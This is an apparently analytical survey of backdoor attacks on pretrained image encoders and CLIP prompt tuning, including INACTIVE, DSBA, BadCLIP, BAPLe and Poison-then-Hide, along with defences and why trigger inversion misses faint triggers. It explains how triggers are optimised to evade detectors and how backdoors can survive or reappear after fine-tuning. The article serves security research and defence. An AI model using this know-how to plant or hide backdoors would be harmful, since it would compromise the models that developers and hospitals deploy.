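The structural similarity index (SSIM) is meant to be closer to human judgement. It compares two images in small windows and multiplies three measures of similarity in each: average brightness, contrast (how widely the values spread around that average) and structure (whether the values rise and fall together). Scores usually range from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical images. Adding 0.01 to every value barely lowers the score, since contrast and structure stay the same. Random speckle of the same PSNR on a clear sky lowers it considerably, because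 the sky had almost no structure.

INACTIVE's separation term encourages smooth changes of colour, which also leave structure largely intact. SSIM may therefore understate how visible this attack's changes are.

### What INACTIVE achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested INACTIVE on five datasets and six pretraining methods. The averages they emphasise (99.09% attack success, an SSIM of 0.976 and a PSNR of 41.07 dB) cover only one of those methods, SimCLR, with six combinations of pretraining and downstream data. The last column below gives the uniform change to every pixel value that would produce each PSNR.

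| Encoder | Attack success | SSIM | PSNR | Equivalent uniform change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, small images | 99.1% | 0.976 | 41.1 dB | 2.3/255 |
| Four other methods, small images | 99.6% | 0.95 | 28.4 dB | 9.7/255 |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | 98.7% | 0.987 | 34.6 dB | 4.8/255 |
| CLIP | 99.95% | 0.98 | 30.1 dB | 8.0/255 |

The attack works almost every time in all four settings, but its triggers are much stronger in the last three than in the first. Even in the first, PSNR ranged from 24 to 47 dB depending on the data.

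Clean accuracy with SimCLR averaged 73.1%, compared with 73.0% for unmodified encoders. For the four other methods, the paper gives only the accuracy after the attack, which was as low as 29% in one case, so we don't know how much the attack lowered accuracy for those methods.

Five trained participants also judged whether ImageNet pictures were triggered, as half of them were. They misjudged 49.5% of the pictures, about what guessing would give, compared with 6.4% for BadEncoder's square. The panel was small, and the researchers acknowledge that slight colour changes can still reveal some triggered images.

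Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all six downstream classifiers, with anomaly indices from 0.88 to 1.61, below its threshold of 2. Zhang and colleagues explain that the defence looks for a trigger with the same pixel pattern on every image. That can't be the whole explanation, because BadEncoder's trigger is a fixed white square and Neural Cleanse also missed it, with indices from 1.25 to 1.94. Neural Cleanse seems to have trouble detecting backdoors inherited from an encoder, whatever the trigger looks like.

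DECREE, from *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), is a better test because it was designed to examine the encoder itself. It reconstructs a trigger and flags the encoder if the trigger's ℓ1 norm is less than a tenth of the largest possible. For the six INACTIVE encoders, this ratio was between 0.15 and 0.39, so DECREE flagged none of them. The results include no scores for clean encoders, so it isn't clear whether a different threshold would have distinguished the INACTIVE encoders from clean ones.

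Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual feature vectors, identified 499 of 500 images with BadEncoder's trigger but none of 500 with INACTIVE's. It missed INACTIVE's images even though the paper's measurements suggest that they don't blend in with clean ones in latent space. As training went on, the statistical distance between clean and triggered vectors grew by about half, and the triggered vectors formed a tight cluster that matched the reference image's vector almost exactly.

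### DSBA and the attacker's resources

*DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) also trains a trigger function in alternation with the encoder. It adds a loss term that matches the overall distribution of triggered feature vectors to that of clean ones, much as the Wasserstein Backdoor does for classifiers. It also trains the trigger function to produce nearly the same perturbation when an image is lightly altered.

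Across nine combinations of data, DSBA succeeded on an average of 96% of triggered images, with a range of 93% to nearly 100%, and lowered clean accuracy by less than three percentage points. Removing the distribution term barely changed the success rate. Neural Cleanse and DECREE both failed to detect the backdoor.

Wang and colleagues also ran an early version of INACTIVE, under its previous name, and found success rates of only 71% to 87%. Neither set of figures shows which attack is stronger, because researchers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own. Results for the older CTRL trigger differ just as much between the two papers, averaging 29% in one and 54% in the other.

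The three attacks make different assumptions about the attacker:

| | BadEncoder | INACTIVE | DSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Provider, or anyone who republishes a clean encoder | The same, with knowledge of the augmentations used in pretraining | Provider who controls pretraining |
| Trigger | One visible square | Computed for each image | Computed for each image |
| Limit on visibility | None | Perceptual measures | Perceptual measures, and a penalty for changes above 8/255 |

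INACTIVE's extra requirement is modest, since developers often publish their augmentations. DSBA assumes the attacker has more control than its procedure uses. The procedure starts from a finished clean encoder, so someone who had only downloaded one could probably follow it. It took about ten hours on a single graphics processor. Wang and colleagues also state that the attacker doesn't know the downstream task, but the method needs reference images for a chosen task and class, so the attacker has to guess what people will build, as with BadEncoder.

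Attackers who can only poison the pretraining images succeed less often. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, CTRL succeeded 62% to 85% of the time when used as its designers intended, and BLTO, a later poisoning method, succeeded 85% to 95% of the time. Both methods also need the downstream images to resemble the poisoned ones.

### Faint to the eye but outside the bound

DSBA enforces its limit of 8/255 only by adding a penalty to the training objective when the largest change exceeds it. A trigger can therefore exceed the limit if this lowers the rest of the loss by more than the penalty adds. If no value in an image changes by more than 8/255, the PSNR is at least 30.1 dB. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, DSBA's published average was 23.2 dB, so at least some of its triggers far exceeded the limit. INACTIVE's average on the same pair was 24.1 dB, which means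 that some values changed by about 16/255 or more.

These triggers still scored above 0.92 on SSIM. An attack can therefore count as invisible by perceptual measures even if its perturbation is well above the ε that other papers use to define a faint trigger. A defender who searches only for perturbations within 8/255 cannot find such a trigger, and can at best find a weaker surrogate.

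## Can the backdoor enter through prompt tuning or survive fine-tuning?

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a CLIP classifier through prompt tuning, without changing CLIP's encoders. Fine-tuning an encoder on clean data often erases a backdoor, but an attacker who anticipates the new task can design one that survives.

### How prompt tuning works

The accuracy of a zero-shot CLIP classifier depends on the wording of its prompts, and good wording is hard to guess. The prompts are phrases, such as "a photo of a truck", that CLIP's text encoder turns into vectors.

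In prompt tuning, a developer uses training to find the prompt. The text encoder receives each word as a list of numbers, called a token embedding, so the developer can replace "a photo of a" with lists that match no real words and adjust them until the classifier labels a few example images correctly. Both encoders stay frozen, meaning their weights don't change.

In CoOp, an early version of the method, the learned tokens are the same for every image. Its successor CoCoOp adds a small network that reads the image's feature vector and writes tokens for that particular image, which helps with classes the developer never trained on. If f is the image encoder, g the text encoder, h the small network and c the name of a class, the class's score for an image x is

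s(f(x), g(h(x), c))

where s is cosine similarity. The image now affects the score twice, through its own vector and through the text vector it is compared with.

### How BadCLIP uses the small network

Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, trained the small network together with a universal trigger δ. Their attacker runs a prompt-tuning service and has a few labelled images per class. Training minimises, averaged over those images,

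−log p(t | x + δ) − log p(y | x)

where p is the probability the classifier gives to a label, t is the target and y the true label. The first term makes triggered images go to the target, and the second keeps clean images correct. No value in δ may exceed 4/255.

A perturbation this small hardly changes the image's vector, but the attacker has trained the small network to respond strongly to that change. Jindal and colleagues found that the vectors of clean and triggered images largely overlapped, while the tokens the network generated for triggered images collapsed into a tight cluster. Those tokens substantially shifted the target's text vector, whereas in a clean model a slight perturbation barely moved the text vectors.

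Bai and colleagues isolated the amplification's contribution by repeating the attack with CoOp-style tokens, which an image cannot influence. The trigger still succeeded 95.3% of the time on the classes used in training (99.5% for the full attack), but only 2.2% of the time on new classes (99.0% for the full attack). Moving the image's vector is therefore nearly enough when the attacker has examples of the victim's classes, and the small network matters mainly for extending the backdoor to other classes. A backdoor trained on ImageNet also worked on ten other datasets, with success rates of 99.8% or more.

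Clean accuracy on the training classes averaged 79.6% over 11 datasets, compared with 80.5% for ordinary CoCoOp. The loss was much larger on new breeds in a set of pet photographs, where accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.7%. A careful customer might notice that difference.

BadCLIP's trigger is fainter than most triggers planted in encoders. Its PSNR averaged 40.5 dB, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2.4/255, and the attack's success rate hardly fell when Bai and colleagues lowered the maximum change to 1/255. The attack also needs little data. In their comparison on STL-10, BadEncoder succeeded almost every time with 50,000 extra images but only 17% of the time with 1,000, while BadCLIP succeeded 98.6% of the time with 16 labelled images per class and no extra images.

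Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor. In a test on photographs of objects, fine-tuning on clean data left the attack's success rate at about 99%, and CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning method meant to remove backdoors, lowered it only to 87–89%. In 2026, however, Jindal and colleagues repeated the attack on ten datasets, and their detector, CLIP-Inspector, identified the target class in nine of the ten models.

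Liang, Zhu and colleagues presented a different attack, also called BadCLIP, at the same 2024 conference. It uses a patch as its trigger and poisons CLIP's training data, which changes the encoders. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) calls this attack "dual-embedding guided", a phrase from the subtitle of Liang and colleagues' paper that helps to tell the two apart. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) seems to confuse them, as it credits Liang and colleagues with Bai and colleagues' work linking image triggers to prompts. Another attack, *BadCLIP++*, uses a trigger that resembles a small QR code.

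### Prompts for medical images

Prompt tuning is attractive to hospitals because they have few labelled images. *BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) attacked four CLIP-type models made for chest X-rays, tissue slides or medical images in general. The attacker trains a fixed prompt together with a whole-image perturbation of up to 8/255, and adds a visible 24×24-pixel patch, which could be a logo or symbol of the kind often found on medical images.

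When Khan and colleagues reproduced the attack, it succeeded on 82% to 100% of triggered images across 12 combinations of model and dataset, and on more than 90% in all but one. Accuracy on clean images mostly held up, but on one X-ray dataset it fell from 58.5% to 47.2%.

These rates measure the faint perturbation combined with a patch. On one set of tissue slides, Hanif and colleagues found that the patch alone succeeded 82.8% of the time, the perturbation alone 93.7%, and the two together 99.9%. At a bound of 2/255, the perturbation added nothing to the patch. BAPLe is therefore evidence that whole-image triggers work in medical prompt tuning, but at twice BadCLIP's bound.

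A prompt is a small file that people can share and use with other models. Khan and colleagues moved poisoned prompts and their triggers between models without retraining them. A backdoor made for MedCLIP had a success rate in BioMedCLIP less than ten percentage points below that of a backdoor trained on BioMedCLIP. A backdoor moved from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP weakened considerably.

They also propose a repair called DePLe, in which the defender trains a new prompt on a small clean dataset and pushes its text vectors away from those of the suspect prompt. Attack success rates fell to between 5% and 67%, while clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. Some of the remaining success must be ordinary misclassification. The rest is probably the trigger acting as a universal adversarial perturbation, since nobody trained the new prompt to respond to the trigger and the encoders were clean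 all along. Repairing the prompt can't fully prevent this effect.

### Why fine-tuning often erases a backdoor

Fine-tuning continues an encoder's training on the developer's own images, usually changing all its weights. Nothing in this training rewards a response to the trigger, so it can overwrite the backdoor. Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor in CLIP using an earlier method, FAB. The trigger worked almost every time before fine-tuning on aerial photographs and 2% of the time afterwards, about the share of images that belong to the target class anyway.

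Some backdoors can survive fine-tuning. *BadCLIP++* (2026) offers a proof that clean fine-tuning can push the weights in a similar direction to backdoor training, in which case fine-tuning does not remove the backdoor. However, that attack leaves an active backdoor in the model, so a defender can test for it before using the model. Jin and colleagues wanted a backdoor that becomes active only after fine-tuning.

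### How Poison-then-Hide prepares for fine-tuning

The attacker in Poison-then-Hide first collects surrogate data, a small set of images resembling those the victim will use. The attack then proceeds in three stages.

**Choosing the trigger.** The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the clean encoder on the surrogate data, to imitate what victims might do. One universal trigger δ then has to work on all the fine-tuned copies but not on the original. It minimises

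a · [−log(1 − p(t | x + δ))] + b · average of [−log pₖ(t | x + δ)]

where p is the original model's probability for the target, pₖ is that of the k-th fine-tuned copy, and a and b are weights.

The attacker poisons the encoder by training it on clean surrogate images with their true labels and on triggered ones with the target label. Two more loss terms keep the encoder's outputs and weights close to those of the original encoder.

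To hide the backdoor, the attacker trains the model further so that triggered images score lower for the target class than for some other class, while preserving the rest of the model's behaviour. The attacker then publishes the encoder.

The backdoor seems to survive fine-tuning much better if the encoder learns the victim's task during poisoning. Jin and colleagues compared saved versions of the encoder that responded to the trigger about equally well but differed in how well they had learned to classify clean aerial photographs. Versions that had learned the task better tended to keep more of the backdoor after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). Jin and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor coming to rely on the same features as the clean task, which fine-tuning is less likely to overwrite. Survival also depends on the trigger. Random noise and a sinusoidal pattern both worked after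 poisoning, but fine-tuning largely erased their effect. The paper's theorems bound how far fine-tuning moves the weights, but Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't explain why the backdoor becomes active again.

The perturbation bound is 8/255, twice BadCLIP's, and the attacker adds the trigger at full strength both when poisoning the encoder and when testing the attack. The method allows a weaker trigger, but the reported success rates are for the full-strength one. The bound makes the trigger faint by the usual numerical standard, but Jin and colleagues do not claim that it is invisible or measure whether people notice it.

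### Two ways to count a success

The usual attack success rate counts every triggered image that the model assigns to the target class, including images that already belong to it. This matters most when there are few classes. In one test on patches of lymph-node tissue, the target class is "no tumour". About half the patches have no tumour, so a useless trigger would score about 50%.

Jin and colleagues therefore also report Flip-ASR, which they measure only on images from outside the target class. An attack succeeds on an image only if adding the trigger changes the model's prediction from a non-target label to the target label. On tissue patches with ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the attack of Yao and colleagues had an ASR of 57.0% but a Flip-ASR of 1.9%.

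The table gives results for Poison-then-Hide after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs. The victim's model had to handle images from a different source than the attacker's, either tissue from a hospital absent from the victim's training data or aerial photographs from another collection, with "parking lot" as the target. DINOv2 is a self-supervised encoder from Meta.

| Model | Tissue, ASR | Tissue, Flip-ASR | Aerial, ASR | Aerial, Flip-ASR |
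|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 71.8% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| CLIP | 73.3% | 17 points above the best rival | 61.0% | 48.9% |
| DINOv2 | 71.5% | 40.5% | 55.8% | 39.7% |

DINOv2's result on tissue is less impressive than its ASR suggests, because half the patches count as successes from the start. Flipping 40% of the other half brings the total to about 70%. The CLIP figures for aerial photographs varied between runs, with a margin of error of 17 to 20 points.

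How much Poison-then-Hide improves on earlier attacks depends on the test. On the aerial photographs, no earlier targeted attack had a Flip-ASR above 18% on any of the three models. On the tissue images with ResNet-50, the Hibernated attack reached 63.3%, not far below Poison-then-Hide. On house numbers, when the attacker and victim used images from the same collection, three attacks had almost the same ASR, between 52% and 54%.

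The evidence that the backdoor is dormant before fine-tuning is also weaker than the rise in ASR suggests. With ResNet-50 and aerial photographs from the attacker's own collection, ASR rose from 0.01% to 87% after fine-tuning. But before fine-tuning, the model classified only 2% of clean photographs correctly, about chance for 45 classes. It could not yet recognise parking lots, so the trigger could hardly be expected to make it predict "parking lot" reliably.

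### When the attacker guesses the wrong task

Even an attacker who correctly anticipates the task and the target class may fail. Jin and colleagues prepared a backdoor using photographs of house numbers, with the digit 2 as the target. Flip-ASR was 45.2% when the victim also fine-tuned on house numbers, but only 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on MNIST, which has the same ten digits in handwriting. The MNIST model classified 99.4% of clean digits correctly. Its ordinary ASR was still 10.4% because about a tenth of the images are labelled 2 without any trigger.

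The backdoor can also disappear if the victim's training data includes clean, correctly labelled versions of the images the attacker poisoned. When the data included all of them, ASR fell from 99.7% to zero. When it included a quarter or half of them, the results varied widely between runs.

Retraining fewer weights may not protect the victim. LoRA fine-tunes a network with less compute by training small additions to it. In a single run on images of house numbers, LoRA updated 2.5% of the parameters, and the attack still succeeded 55% of the time. Jin and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor also survives prompt tuning.

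### Defences against Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences, mostly on ResNet-50 models for aerial photographs. They ran DECREE and Neural Cleanse on five backdoored encoders as published and five after fine-tuning. DECREE flagged none of the ten. Neural Cleanse flagged one fine-tuned model, but the true target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. Neither raised a false alarm on ten clean models.

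Two other defences try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. Fine-pruning disables the parts of a network that clean images activate least. MIMIC trains the suspect encoder to imitate a reference encoder, which in these tests was either clean or a pruned copy of the backdoored one.

| Defence | Applied to | ASR straight afterwards | ASR after further clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
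| None | Published encoder | 0.01% | 87.1% |
| Fine-pruning | Published encoder | 0.2% | 60.5% |
| Fine-pruning | Fine-tuned model | 20.1% | 47.6% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Published encoder | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Fine-tuned model | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Published encoder | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Fine-tuned model | 2.9% | 25.1% |

A defender who measured success only right after the repair would wrongly conclude that MIMIC had worked. Fine-pruning a fine-tuned model also cut its accuracy from 93% to 62%, so its owner would have to train it further, and that training restored much of the backdoor. MIMIC did best with a truly clean reference, but a defender who has a clean encoder could often use it instead of repairing the backdoored one.

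MARTINI, which reconstructs a trigger and retrains the model to resist it, initially reduced accuracy from 92% to 62% and left ASR above 99%. After further fine-tuning, ASR was still 81.5%. Jin and colleagues say they applied MARTINI to an already fine-tuned model, but that model's starting figures match those of the poisoned encoder before the hiding stage, so the comparison with the other defences is uncertain. DeDe, which filters suspicious images, rejected 79% of clean images for ResNet-50 and 89% for CLIP. Among the images it let through, ASR was still 96% and 66% respectively.

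CLIP-Inspector, which searches for faint whole-image triggers, was the exception. After some adaptation, it flagged all five CLIP models that Jin and colleagues tested. Retraining with the reconstructed triggers reduced ASR to 2.15%, about the rate expected without a backdoor, and clean accuracy stayed at 95%. The team tried it only on CLIP, and they report neither how often it flags clean models in this setting nor whether the backdoor returns after more fine-tuning. The missing fine-tuning test matters because the other repairs looked best before that step.

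## How does trigger inversion work, and why does it miss faint triggers?

Trigger inversion looks for the smallest change that makes a model give the same output for every image. If the change is much smaller for one class than for the others, that class is probably the target of a backdoor. In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues count inversion by gradient descent among the most effective ways to detect backdoors, citing results from the TrojAI detection competition. But these methods often miss faint whole-image triggers. This is only partly because such triggers cover too many pixels for a search that favours small triggers, which is the common explanation.

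### Neural Cleanse searches every class

Most later methods build on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). It takes a large change to make a clean traffic-sign classifier label every picture a stop sign. If the classifier has a backdoor, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works on every picture can be no larger than the trigger.

The search describes a possible trigger by a mask m and a pattern p. The mask has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pattern has a colour for each pixel. Stamping them on an image x gives

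x′ = (1 − m)x + mp

Where the mask m is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where m is 0, the pixel stays the same. Values in between mix the two. The attacks known at the time used only 0 and 1, but intermediate values let the defender adjust the mask by gradient descent.

For a candidate class t, Neural Cleanse minimises, over the defender's clean images,

L(f(x′), t) + λ · ‖m‖₁

The first term is the classification penalty from LIRA's objective, and the second is the ℓ1 norm of the mask (the sum of its values) multiplied by a weight λ. Without the second term, the search could cover every image with a picture of class t. The procedure adjusts λ throughout the search to shrink the mask while the model still classifies more than 99% of the images as t.

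The defender repeats this for every class, which can be slow. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, each search took 14.6 seconds and the whole scan took 5.2 hours. Dropping the least suspicious classes after about ten rounds cut the scan to 1.3 hours.

The last step is to check whether any class has an abnormally small mask. Suppose the mask sizes for seven classes are 12, 52, 56, 60, 64, 68 and 72. The median is 60, and the distances from it are 48, 8, 4, 0, 4, 8 and 12, which have a median of 8. Neural Cleanse multiplies this median distance by 1.4826 to get 11.9, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median mask size divided by the scaled median distance. For the class with a mask size of 12, this is 48/11.9, or about 4. Neural Cleanse flags a class as backdoored if its index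 is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. All the backdoored models had an index above 3 and all the clean ones were below 2. The recovered patterns sent at least 97.5% of images to the target, but they often differed from the attacker's trigger:

| Backdoored model | Mask size of the real trigger | Mask size of the recovered one |
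|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 23 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 311 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 574 |

The trigger in the first four models was a white square in the corner of the image, and the search found a similar pattern in the same place. The last two models came from an attack that designs its trigger to excite chosen neurons inside the network. Other patterns can excite the same neurons, and the search found much smaller ones elsewhere in the image.

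All these triggers were visible and covered at most 7% of the image. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the square on traffic signs beyond 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the index fell below 2. The limit depends on the size of the clean classes' masks. It was 18% for handwritten digits, but 39% for the model with 1,283 faces. A faint whole-image trigger is large without being obvious. Wang and colleagues noted that an attacker might find a way to achieve this, but left it to future work.

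### Pixel Backdoor counts changed pixels

Neural Cleanse is worse at finding small triggers than its objective suggests. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) used it to find a pattern that would make a clean CIFAR-10 classifier mistake planes for dogs. The pattern it found changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of planes. Many of the mask values were below 0.1, but they still mattered. When the researchers removed the weakest changes step by step, the success rate began to fall quickly at about 150 pixels. Their own method, Pixel Backdoor, found a 39-pixel pattern that worked on 83% of planes.

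One proposed explanation for the missed triggers is that inversion multiplies the mask m by the pattern p. The effect of changing either one depends on the other, so the search can get stuck at a solution that no small adjustment improves, even though a much better one exists.

Pixel Backdoor therefore has no mask. It adds a change directly to the image, using two variables, b₊ and b₋, for each colour value:

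x′ = clip[x + ½(tanh b₊ + 1) − ½(tanh b₋ + 1)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1. One brightens the value and the other darkens it, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The penalty adds up similar S-shaped terms, using only the largest of the three colours at each pixel. Because the curve is nearly flat at both ends, most terms settle close to 0 or 1, so their sum roughly counts the changed pixels and serves as a smooth substitute for the ℓ0 norm. If a single curve ran from full darkening to full brightening, "no change" would lie on its steepest part, where the search would rarely settle.

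A method that looks for a handful of pixels ought to be even worse at detecting whole-image triggers. But on four models with the image-bending attack WaNet, it did better:

| Training data | Neural Cleanse index | Pixel Backdoor index |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.51 | 3.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| GTSRB | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| CelebA (faces) | 1.03 | 3.04 |

With the threshold at 2, Neural Cleanse missed all four models, while Pixel Backdoor detected them all. Tao and colleagues explain that the models had learned to respond to simple features such as curly lines. A few pixels can apparently imitate these features, so a small trigger may also activate a backdoor planted with a whole-image trigger. This doesn't always hold, since Pixel Backdoor missed most of the WaNet targets that Jindal and colleagues planted in prompt-tuned CLIP models in 2026.

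### DECREE searches without classes

Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor both need a list of classes, and an encoder has none. A defender could train a classifier on the encoder and scan that, but Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 why this is unreliable. They backdoored an encoder so that its output for triggered images resembled its output for a picture of the digit 1. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in a classifier for house numbers, with an index of 2.18. In classifiers for objects and traffic signs, which have no class for the digit, the index was only 1.23 and 1.49.

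DECREE relies on a side effect of attacks on encoders. If the attacker pulls every triggered image towards one target, the triggered images also end up close to each other. Among 1,024 images, the average cosine similarity in a backdoored encoder was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29.

DECREE stamps one mask and pattern on a batch of clean images and minimises

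‖m‖₁, subject to: average of s(f(x′ᵢ), f(x′ⱼ)) > 0.99

where f is now the encoder, s is cosine similarity, and the average covers all pairs of images i and j in the batch. The defender needs neither labels nor a guess at the target, and a scan of a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. (The formula for stamping in the paper has the mask the other way round, so that 1 leaves a pixel unchanged, but minimising the mask makes sense only in the form used here.)

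DECREE has no other classes to compare, so it uses a fixed threshold to decide whether a recovered trigger is small. It divides the trigger's ℓ1 norm by the largest ℓ1 norm an input image can have, which is 3,072 for a 32×32 colour image. An encoder counts as backdoored if this normalised mask size is below 0.1. For a 10×10 white square, the recovered triggers had an average norm of 114, which gives a normalised size of 0.037. For a 14×14 square, the normalised size was still only 0.049, because the encoder had learned to respond to just part of the square.

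Feng and colleagues tested 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones. The attacks were of three types:

- BadEncoder on encoders trained only on images, with an image as the target
- BadEncoder on CLIP, again with an image as the target
- poisoning of CLIP's training data, with captions such as "a photo of a truck" as the target

DECREE's accuracy was 99.1% for targets from the traffic signs, 97.7% for those from the house numbers and 99.1% for those from STL-10. It wrongly flagged the same two clean encoders in each group, and it missed three backdoored encoders, all with captions as the target.

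These figures don't measure how well DECREE detects faint triggers, because the attacks in the main test all used white squares. WaNet hardly worked in encoders, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and neither did another invisible trigger, so DECREE had no working backdoor to find. The faint CTRL trigger did produce a working backdoor, but its normalised mask size was about 0.23, and DECREE missed it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the method for patches and that CTRL was outside its scope.

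An attacker who knows about DECREE can also train the encoder to keep triggered images further apart. In one test this raised the normalised mask size from 0.056 to 0.14, above the threshold, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.9%.

### Stamping a pattern and adding one

Neural Cleanse and DECREE stamp a pattern on the image, whereas attacks such as BadCLIP add one. Subtracting x from the stamping formula gives the change to each pixel:

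x′ − x = m(p − x)

The change to each pixel depends on its original value. Suppose m is 0.02 and the pattern is white, so p = 1. A black pixel becomes brighter by 0.02 and a mid-grey one by 0.01, while a white pixel stays the same. An additive trigger instead adds a fixed δ to each pixel, whatever the image. If δ is 0.01, black and grey pixels both become brighter by 0.01, and only pixels already within 0.01 of white change by less.

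Stamping could imitate this faint, uniform change if the colour p could be any number, because a tiny mask m and a huge p would change every image by almost exactly mp. But p has to be a valid colour value, between 0 and 1. To brighten pixels by 0.01 on average when their average value is 0.5, the mask has to be at least 0.02. The change then varies from 0 to 0.02 between images, so it is right on average but can be off by 0.01, which is as large as the trigger itself.

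The ℓ1 penalty on a copy blended in this faintly can be much smaller than the penalty on an opaque patch. On a 32×32 image, a mask of 0.02 at every pixel has a size of 1,024 × 0.02, or about 20.5, roughly a fifth of the 100 for an opaque 10×10 patch. In DECREE, the blend's normalised mask size would be at most 0.02, far below the threshold of 0.1. If either search converged on such a blend, and it worked, the defender would probably detect the backdoor.

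The blend compares less favourably with a patch on larger images. At 224×224 pixels, it has a size of about 1,004, compared with 576 for a 24×24 patch. But Neural Cleanse compares classes within one model, and clean classes also tend to have larger masks on larger images.

Experiments suggest that the difference between stamping and adding matters less than whether the trigger is the same on every image. In the tests for *UNICORN*, Wang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 classifiers with several kinds of backdoor and measured how often the recovered patterns worked:

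| Backdoor | What the trigger does | Success of the recovered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | covers one area | 92.4% |
| Blend | mixes in a fixed picture | 90.8% |
| SIG | overlays a fixed wave pattern | 89.7% |
| WaNet | bends the image | 61.9% |
| BppAttack | reduces the number of colour shades | 55.8% |

Blend stamps its pattern with the same mask value everywhere, so Neural Cleanse can represent it exactly. Neural Cleanse can only approximate SIG's trigger, but its success rate was almost the same. The rate was much lower for WaNet and BppAttack, whose changes depend on the image's content. These results cover one type of network, and Blend and SIG are usually stronger than the faintest triggers. Neural Cleanse can also miss a fixed pattern, as it did with DEFEAT's universal perturbation.

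### Which pixels does each search prefer?

The ℓ1 penalty allows a faint whole-image trigger, but it may favour a more concentrated pattern that also works. A simple approximation shows why. Assume that small changes raise the target's score in proportion to their size, so that

gain = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where δᵢ is the change to pixel i and gᵢ is the pixel's sensitivity, meaning how much the score rises per unit of change. A negative sensitivity means that darkening the pixel raises the score.

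The gain can't exceed the largest absolute sensitivity multiplied by the sum of the sizes of the changes. The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm therefore changes only the most sensitive pixel. If that pixel reaches black or white before the gain is large enough, the search also changes the next most sensitive one.

An ℓ∞ search instead limits every change to ε and has no reason to leave a useful pixel alone. The best choice is

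δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ)

which changes every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction helps. The gain is then ε times the sum of all the sensitivities, again ignoring signs.

Take an image of four mid-grey pixels with sensitivities of 4, −3, 2 and −1, and suppose the model changes its answer when the gain reaches 1:

| | Sensitivity | Smallest change in ℓ1 | Smallest change in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 4 | +0.25 | +0.1 |
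| Pixel 2 | −3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Pixel 3 | 2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Pixel 4 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Gain | | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of changes | | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Largest change | | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Both solutions work, but the ℓ1 search chooses the first because its total change is smaller, even though the change to one pixel is two and a half times as strong. If the required gain were 2.6, the first pixel would turn white, for a gain of 2, and the second would darken by 0.2 to supply the rest. If an attacker had planted the even pattern with ε = 0.1, neither ℓ1 solution would resemble it much.

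Neural Cleanse penalises the mask rather than the change it produces. A mid-grey pixel can change by at most half the mask value, so the one-pixel solution needs a mask of 0.5, while the even solution needs 0.2 at each of the four pixels, or 0.8 in total. The one-pixel solution therefore still has the lower penalty. On real images, the penalty also favours pixels whose colour differs strongly from the pattern's, because the same mask value produces a larger change there.

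Real networks are not linear, so the argument holds only as a tendency. Sensitivities differ between images and shift as the pixels change, and a model trained on a faint pattern may hardly react to one bright dot. If all pixels were equally sensitive, one large change and many small ones with the same total effect would have the same ℓ1 norm. This may help explain the hundreds of weak changes that Neural Cleanse left in the plane-to-dog test. Jindal and colleagues describe the opposite outcome, in which methods with an ℓ1 penalty push a few pixels to extreme values and fail to reconstruct imperceptible triggers. A single mask can also contain some strong values and many weak ones.

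Faint solutions may also be harder for a stamping search to reach. The pattern affects the image only through the product mp, so where m is 0.02, a change to p has a fiftieth of the effect it would have at m = 1, and the search has little signal about which colours to choose. Neural Cleanse uses the Adam optimiser, which adapts its step sizes and probably makes up for some of this.

CLIP-Inspector adds a perturbation with an ℓ∞ bound instead of using a mask and an ℓ1 penalty. This suits the triggers the method was designed for, but the defender has to guess the bound.

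### Three kinds of failure

A report that inversion "fails" on a trigger may mean that the search found nothing suspicious, found a different perturbation that also works, or flagged a clean class.

Neural Cleanse produces a pattern for every class and flags a class only if its pattern is unusually small compared with the others. It can therefore miss a backdoor even after recovering the right trigger. Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for many classes of traffic sign and recovered the right trigger for each. But once more than 8 of the 43 classes had a backdoor, small patterns were too common for the outlier test to single them out. A person looking at the patterns could still have noticed the triggers.

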